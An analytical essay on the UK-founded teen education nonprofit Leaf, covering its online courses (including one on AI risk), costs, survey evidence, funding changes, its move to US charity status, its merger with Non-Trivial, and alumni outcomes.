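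Only about 15% of the applications were for the course on the dangers of AI, which suggests that most of the teenagers Leaf can reach won't apply for such a course, even one advertised a year after ChatGPT had made the subject famous. If Leaf wants able mathematicians to think about AI risk, it will find many more of them by advertising mathematics and introducing AI risk later. That depends on students continuing after the first course. Among Fellows, the top tier that year, 68% of those on the AI course signed up for a follow-up, as did 32% of those on the other two. The options included the mathematics course and Leaf's version of AI Safety Fundamentals, a course by the training organisation BlueDot Impact. Harris doesn't say how many mathematics students chose the AI option, which is the number that would best test this approach.

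Teaching more students also proved fairly easy. Former students led discussion groups, and Harris thought they did it well enough that he could make each course 50% larger without hiring anyone from outside. He had put much less effort into the AI curriculum than into the others, yet Fellows across the courses gave an average of 9.0 out of 10 when asked how likely they were to recommend the courses. He took this as a sign that Leaf could add new courses quickly. It could also mean that the score depends more on the other participants and the discussions than on the material, which would make it a poor measure of a curriculum.

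### What the courses cost

Harris put the cost of the early 2024 courses at about £30,000, or about £250 for each Fellow who completed one and £40 for each completion at any level. Those figures imply about 120 Fellows and 750 completions, many of them by Independent Learners. Parents donated £5,600, nearly a fifth of the cost. The courses cost far less per student than the 2021 pilot, which cost roughly $5,000 per student, though Harris doesn't say how much of his own time the £30,000 covers.

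Later that year Jonah Boucher, by then Leaf's managing director, gave revised estimates for the same courses when a reader asked for more data. Leaf now put the cost at £199 per completed Fellow, £5.15 per hour of direct engagement, £26 for each connection that Fellows and Finalists made, and £1,237 per "highly engaged EA". If all the highly engaged EAs were Fellows, they would make up about one in six Fellows.

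The last estimate deserves the most caution, because Boucher didn't explain what counted as highly engaged, and it is hard to tell within months of a five-week course whether a 17-year-old will stay interested. The early signs after the 2022 residential had been more promising than the later results.

### What the students reported

Most Fellows in early 2024 said that their career plans had changed, and most said the same of their views about the world's most important problems. Harris listed both among the findings he was especially excited about. They are encouraging, but weak evidence that the courses had much effect. A changed plan can mean anything from choosing a new degree to adding a job to a list of possibilities. Good students may also give answers meant to please, as Hurford warned, and some would have changed their plans anyway.

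One student who took an early 2023 online course and then the Changemakers Fellowship has described giving up a plan to study medicine after years of preparation. The student had found Leaf while looking for summer schools. The online course included the argument that a single doctor usually makes less difference than people assume, because others share the work, but the student skimmed that lesson at first. At the residential, a speaker who had moved from medicine into vaccine research gave a talk on pandemics and answered questions at length, and months of emails and further talks followed. The student eventually chose biomedical science and thanks Leaf warmly for making the change easier, but personal circumstances unconnected with Leaf had also made medicine impractical. A survey that counted this as a career change wouldn't show how much of it was due to Leaf, or whether the online course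 would have been enough without the week in Oxford.

The Changemakers survey gives a more general reason for doubt, because its participants reported new plans about as often as the history students did, yet their programme disappointed Harris once he had a comparison group. Leaf has not published a similar comparison for any of its online courses, and late in 2025 it still listed tracking alumni's choices among its plans for 2026. Harris therefore expanded the online courses on the basis of easier tests than the fairly demanding one he used before dropping the residentials.

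Harris was probably still right to move the programmes online. An online course may do much less for each student than a residential, but it can reach many more students for the same money, and in 2024 far more of them wanted to come. In May 2024 he planned to repeat all three courses that summer and add one on biology and medicine. He has since advised people who run such projects to consider demand. In *You need user buy-in to scale your impact* (2026), he argues that a plausible theory of how a programme does good is often not enough, because people who don't want the programme are less likely to act on its advice and it will struggle to grow. But popularity can't make up for having no effect, and he says programmes need both.

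## How did a small UK project become a US nonprofit?

By late 2024, Leaf had enough money for one more cohort and no funder after that. About a year later it was a US charity, and an American funder, Carina Initiatives, was paying for its courses. In 2026 it took in a second programme for teenagers, Non-Trivial. Leaf hasn't explained in its posts why it registered in the United States, but the choice made sense because its managing director lives in Vermont, its new funder works on American education, and it wanted American students.

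### Grants to individuals

When Harris advertised for staff in May 2023, he called Leaf "an independent nonprofit" without naming a company or charity behind it. Public grants data list the EA Infrastructure Fund's awards under the names of the people who ran Leaf, first Holness-Tofts and then Harris. Leaf may have had no legal body of its own, but a funder can also make a personal grant to someone who runs a registered organisation.

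According to the data, the fund gave Harris $242,938 in January 2022 and $317,062 later that year. Leaf dates the second grant to early 2023. One may be the date of the decision and the other the date of payment. The two grants total $560,000, about seven times what the fund had given Holness-Tofts. The fund's reasons for backing Harris are harder to find than its reasons for backing the pilot. Barnes and Zhang explained that the fund was short of capacity after 2021 and replaced its regular reports with an online database of grants.

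The online courses cost less than the programmes for which Harris had raised the second grant, so the grant lasted much longer than he had planned, and Leaf was still mostly funded by it in late 2024.

### From Harris to Boucher

Harris was still Managing Director in May 2024, when he wrote that he might look for a replacement that autumn if he changed his mind about where he was most useful. By the time Leaf appealed for money late that year, Jonah Boucher was Managing Director and Harris was President. Boucher had taught maths and science for five years, taken a master's degree in education at Harvard, and supported university effective altruism groups.

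By July 2025, Harris was working full-time at the Centre for Effective Altruism, where he leads the online courses. In his spare time he was also a manager of the EA Infrastructure Fund, which had paid for most of Leaf's work, while serving as Leaf's President. The overlap may never have mattered, because the earliest sign of him in the fund role is a December 2024 post about what the fund hoped to support. That was well after Leaf's last known grant from the fund, and Leaf was soon relying on another funder. In October 2026, his profile on the Centre for Effective Altruism's forum listed the fund among his past jobs. It still named him as President of Leaf's board, though it credited Boucher with most of the hard work. Leaf also lists him as an adviser, along with Joy Weirsum and Peter McIntyre.

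A new Head of Courses, identified only as Sam in Leaf's posts, took over much of the daily work in time for the winter 2026 cohort. Sam manages the staff, marking and communication with students. By September 2026, Leaf described Sam as its leader, while Boucher ran the whole nonprofit. Claire MacDonald was Safeguarding Lead in 2024. Leaf's September 2026 summary of its leadership doesn't include that post, but it isn't a full staff list.

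### The appeal that raised nothing

In May 2024 Harris thought another grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund was "likely but not guaranteed", and he wanted more than one donor. An employee of Manifund, a website where people can fund projects directly, commented on Leaf's review of its pilots and suggested posting an application on the site. Boucher posted one later that year, asking for £70,000 (about $90,000) to keep Leaf running and growing for the next 6 to 12 months. He also offered to share budgets ranging from £30,000 to £150,000.

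Leaf had enough left from Harris's grant to run a cohort in summer 2025. It wanted new money mainly to pay for more of Boucher's time and for part-time contractors. By then it had approached several funders, but one had refused without giving feedback and none had promised anything. Boucher wrote that donations would let him commit to Leaf without having to look for another job, and that if Leaf closed, any remaining money would go back to the EA Infrastructure Fund.

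The Manifund page raised $0. The appeal left out the cost estimates that Boucher later gave in a comment. Leaf's fuller evidence was in a 35-page report, which people had to request by explaining their background and interest. That probably didn't help persuade anyone deciding quickly whether to give £50. Money was also getting tighter for projects like Leaf. In May 2025 Harris announced that the EA Infrastructure Fund had become "more funding constrained".

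### An American funder and a US charity

Carina Initiatives says it aims to build a better system for developing mathematical talent in the United States, one that "sends more kids from more communities to the frontiers of science and technology". By late 2025 it had agreed to fund Leaf's programmes through summer 2026, and by September 2026 Leaf was calling it a multi-year "anchor funder". Leaf doesn't say how much Carina gives.

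Leaf would clearly appeal to a funder of mathematical talent like this one, because mathematics was by far its most popular course in early 2024 and it already used a puzzle test to select students. Unlike the EA Infrastructure Fund, though, such a funder has no particular reason to care whether students ever hear of effective altruism. Leaf has still kept its older subjects, and the AI course ran in both 2026 cohorts.

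In 2025 Leaf also became a 501(c)(3), the US tax status of a charitable nonprofit. American donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3) from their taxable income, and American foundations can usually fund one with less paperwork than a project abroad. Carina may have wanted Leaf to have this status, though Leaf reports the status and the funding together without saying they are connected. A US launch came first among Leaf's plans for 2026. It was looking for paid facilitators at top American universities and for unpaid advice on expansion, finance and governance.

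### What parents pay

Parents donated £16,616 to Leaf in 2024, or about $21,000 at the exchange rate in its appeal. For winter 2026, Leaf replaced donations with tuition in four tiers: Free, Subsidised, Standard and Supporter. It gave a free place to everyone who asked, and 42% of families took one. Leaf reported that its revenue had doubled even though the share of free places had risen by 15 percentage points.

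Before the cohort, Leaf and Non-Trivial told prospective applicants that most students paid about $200. That is consistent with the $45,000 Leaf collected, which averages about $211 per paying student if 58% of the 368 students paid.

The table combines the totals that Leaf published for its two 2026 cohorts with some estimates worked out from them.

| | Winter 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 3,901 | 3,580 |
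| Accepted (estimate) | 437 | 483 |
| Earned a certificate | 320 | 364 |
| Independent Learners who finished | 657 | 470 |
| Tuition | $45,000 | $59,000 |
| Surplus over the cohort's own costs | about $10,000 | about $19,000 |
| Cohort cost per certificate (estimate) | about $110 | about $110 |

Another copy of the same post, by Non-Trivial and Leaf, puts the summer surplus at $18,000, which makes little difference.

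In 2024 Harris expected parents to cover 10% to 40% of an online programme's costs. In winter 2026 they covered almost 130% of the costs that Leaf ties to a particular cohort, and in the summer about 145%. Those costs exclude curriculum work between cohorts, facilitator training, insurance and legal fees. They probably also exclude much of the senior staff's pay, since Leaf says they are not its full operating costs. The two surpluses add up to less than $30,000, which wouldn't pay a full-time manager for a year. Leaf says its winter students cost "effectively zero" each, which is true if only the cohort's costs are counted, but the organisation still needs Carina. Leaf hasn't published its total costs in these posts, but US charities of any size have to file public annual returns, and Leaf's should eventually show them.

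Tuition also gives Leaf a stronger reason to offer what parents will pay for. In its summer 2026 flyer, Leaf promises preparation for "impactful study at top colleges" and advice on college and job applications. It has advertised this kind of help since at least early 2024, when parents' money mattered much less.

### Larger groups and more countries

Leaf also made its teaching cheaper. In 2024 students met in tutorial groups of about five. Boucher planned to replace these with seminars of 10 to 30, hoping to halve the cost per Fellow, and said recent experiments suggested that students' experience would hardly suffer. In summer 2025 Leaf taught 367 students, about twice as many as the summer before, at half the net cost to its funders. Larger contributions from parents also reduce that net cost, so the drop doesn't show how much larger groups saved.

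Students still liked the courses. Asked how likely they were to recommend them, they gave an average of 8.6 out of 10 in winter 2026 and 8.7 in the summer. Fellows had given 9.0 in early 2024, but they were a smaller and more closely supported group, so the slight drop may have nothing to do with the seminars.

Leaf moved some of the individual attention to the end of the course. After the summer 2025 courses, it chose about 1% of the original applicants for a follow-on group and called them Fellows, reusing the name of the previous year's top tier. It helped them develop 35 project proposals and gave them longer-term mentoring, at a cost of about $142 each. Harris had seen some demand for this in early 2024, when 32% of the Fellows on the history course proposed projects of their own.

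The list of courses changed less. The biology course that Harris had planned for summer 2024 became a regular one. Leaf also piloted a course on biological risks and considered others on economics, animal advocacy and s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale). It replaced the unpopular history course with one on policy. Leaf gave no reason for this in its summer 2026 flyer, but policy probably sounds more useful to a teenager thinking about careers.

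The winter 2026 cohort was the first open to students anywhere. Leaf had previously limited its courses to the UK for legal and practical reasons, although Harris had planned to add the Republic of Ireland in summer 2024. Applications came from more than 90 countries. Some students found the call times inconvenient, and the share of accepted applicants who enrolled dropped from 92% to 84%. For the summer cohort, Leaf asked for fluent English speakers who could join live sessions in the afternoon or evening, British or US time.

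Opening to applicants worldwide didn't bring Leaf many more of them. It had about 3,500 in summer 2024 and 3,580 in summer 2026, although the appeal in between had aimed to double the number in a year. Leaf now runs more cohorts a year, so each may draw a smaller share of the demand. Leaf and Non-Trivial hope to teach 1,600 students in their main programmes in 2026–27, about twice as many as in 2026 up to September. To do that, they will need to attract many more strong applicants or lower their admission standards. Leaf's acceptance rate had already risen from 11.2% in the winter to 13.5% in the summer. The next cohort was due to run from 12 October to 22 November 2026.

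### Did more students finish?

Leaf reported that 87% of students earned certificates in winter 2026, up from 68% in the previous cohort, and that 76% did so in summer 2026. These percentages may not be comparable, because Leaf seems to have changed which students it counted. The 87% is a share of the 368 students who enrolled, but the 76% seems to be a share of all those accepted, including those who never started. As a share of those accepted, the winter figure is about 73%, so completion probably rose slightly in the summer.

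The improvement in winter 2026 is also smaller on this basis. If the earlier 68% was a share of those enrolled, then about 63% of accepted students finished in summer 2025, and the gain was about 10 percentage points instead of 19, which is still good. The share of students who handed in a few of the five activities and then stopped fell from 25% to 8%. Sam noted that every course had improved by at least 10 points, and credited clearer messages to students and a smoother system for feedback and weekly work. But Leaf introduced tuition in the same cohort, and people who have paid $200 for a course may be more inclined to finish it.

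A smaller share of all applicants now finish the material on their own. About a third completed a course at some level in summer 2024, compared with about a quarter in winter 2026 and slightly fewer in summer 2026. Leaf may have changed what it counts as completion, since in 2024 it required only five hours of content.

Students' reports of changed career plans rose from 4.7 to 5.1 on a ten-point scale between summer 2025 and winter 2026, and 82.5% of the winter students said their views on the most pressing problems had shifted. Leaf sensibly suspected that the score rose partly because fewer students arrived committed to a single degree, so the increase may be weak evidence that the teaching improved.

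### Non-Trivial joins Leaf

Non-Trivial began as a free website with interactive five-to-ten-minute lessons. According to its launch post, the first course covered topics such as expected value, donations and career choice. By 2026 it ran research programmes in stages. Students began with Research Foundations, an introduction to research, and the strongest went on to a summer fellowship, where they did a project with a mentor.

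At the start of 2026, Leaf and Non-Trivial were still separate and called a formal merger of their courses and research programmes "one future possibility". By June, Boucher was describing himself as chief executive of Non-Trivial. By September, Non-Trivial had moved into Leaf Inc., the US charity, though the two kept their own names, applications and programmes. They recruit the same kind of teenager and now share a leader, an alumni database and an online community, so running two nonprofits would have duplicated much of the administration.

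Non-Trivial's puzzle-based selection is even stricter than Leaf's. The median student accepted to its Research Foundations programme in 2026 scored just below the 99.9th percentile for adults, while Leaf's winter Finalists averaged the 91st. Research Foundations accepted 532 students, and 417 finished. Non-Trivial then took 137 students from 26 countries into its fellowship, and 125 of them completed projects. It said that nobody had reported harm from the content, the ideology or other people in Research Foundations through its feedback or anonymous forms. This is reassuring, although the 115 students who dropped out may have been less likely to fill in a form.

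The merger made the charity more dependent on donors. Non-Trivial is free by default, gives out grants and scholarships, and spent about $300,000 on its two programmes in 2026. Leaf's two cohorts had direct costs of about $75,000, excluding staff pay, which Non-Trivial's figure may include. Tuition from the parents of Leaf students could cover only a small part of Non-Trivial's spending.

### Where the alumni went

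Leaf and Non-Trivial have recorded what more than 500 recent alumni did next. Over half of those who reported starting university were at an Ivy League university or one in the global top ten. More than 40 alumni were staff, organisers or fellows at university groups or organisations in effective altruism or AI safety, such as Redwood Research, SecureBio or the AI Futures Project. Others had published papers, won olympiad medals, founded nonprofits or written AI legislation that became law in a US state.

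These records are impressive, but it's unclear how much Leaf contributed to them. Leaf picks students partly for high scores on a reasoning test, and such teenagers tend to win medals and get into famous universities anyway. The list also includes alumni of Non-Trivial, which is even more selective. It covers only a minority of the two programmes' alumni, since Leaf alone had more than 3,000 course alumni on its mailing list by late 2025, and people with good news are easier to trace and more likely to write in. Leaf is most likely to have helped with the jobs and fellowships in AI safety, because it sends alumni such opportunities. The two programmes made more than 1,500 individual referrals in 2026, but Leaf doesn't say how many led to a place.

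A smaller result from winter 2026 is better evidence. Leaf referred 43 of its graduates to Research Foundations. Twenty had not applied to Non-Trivial, and Non-Trivial had already rejected the other 23 but accepted them after they did well at Leaf. Those 23 would almost certainly not have had a place that spring without Leaf's course, though a place on a sister programme is only an early step towards a career.
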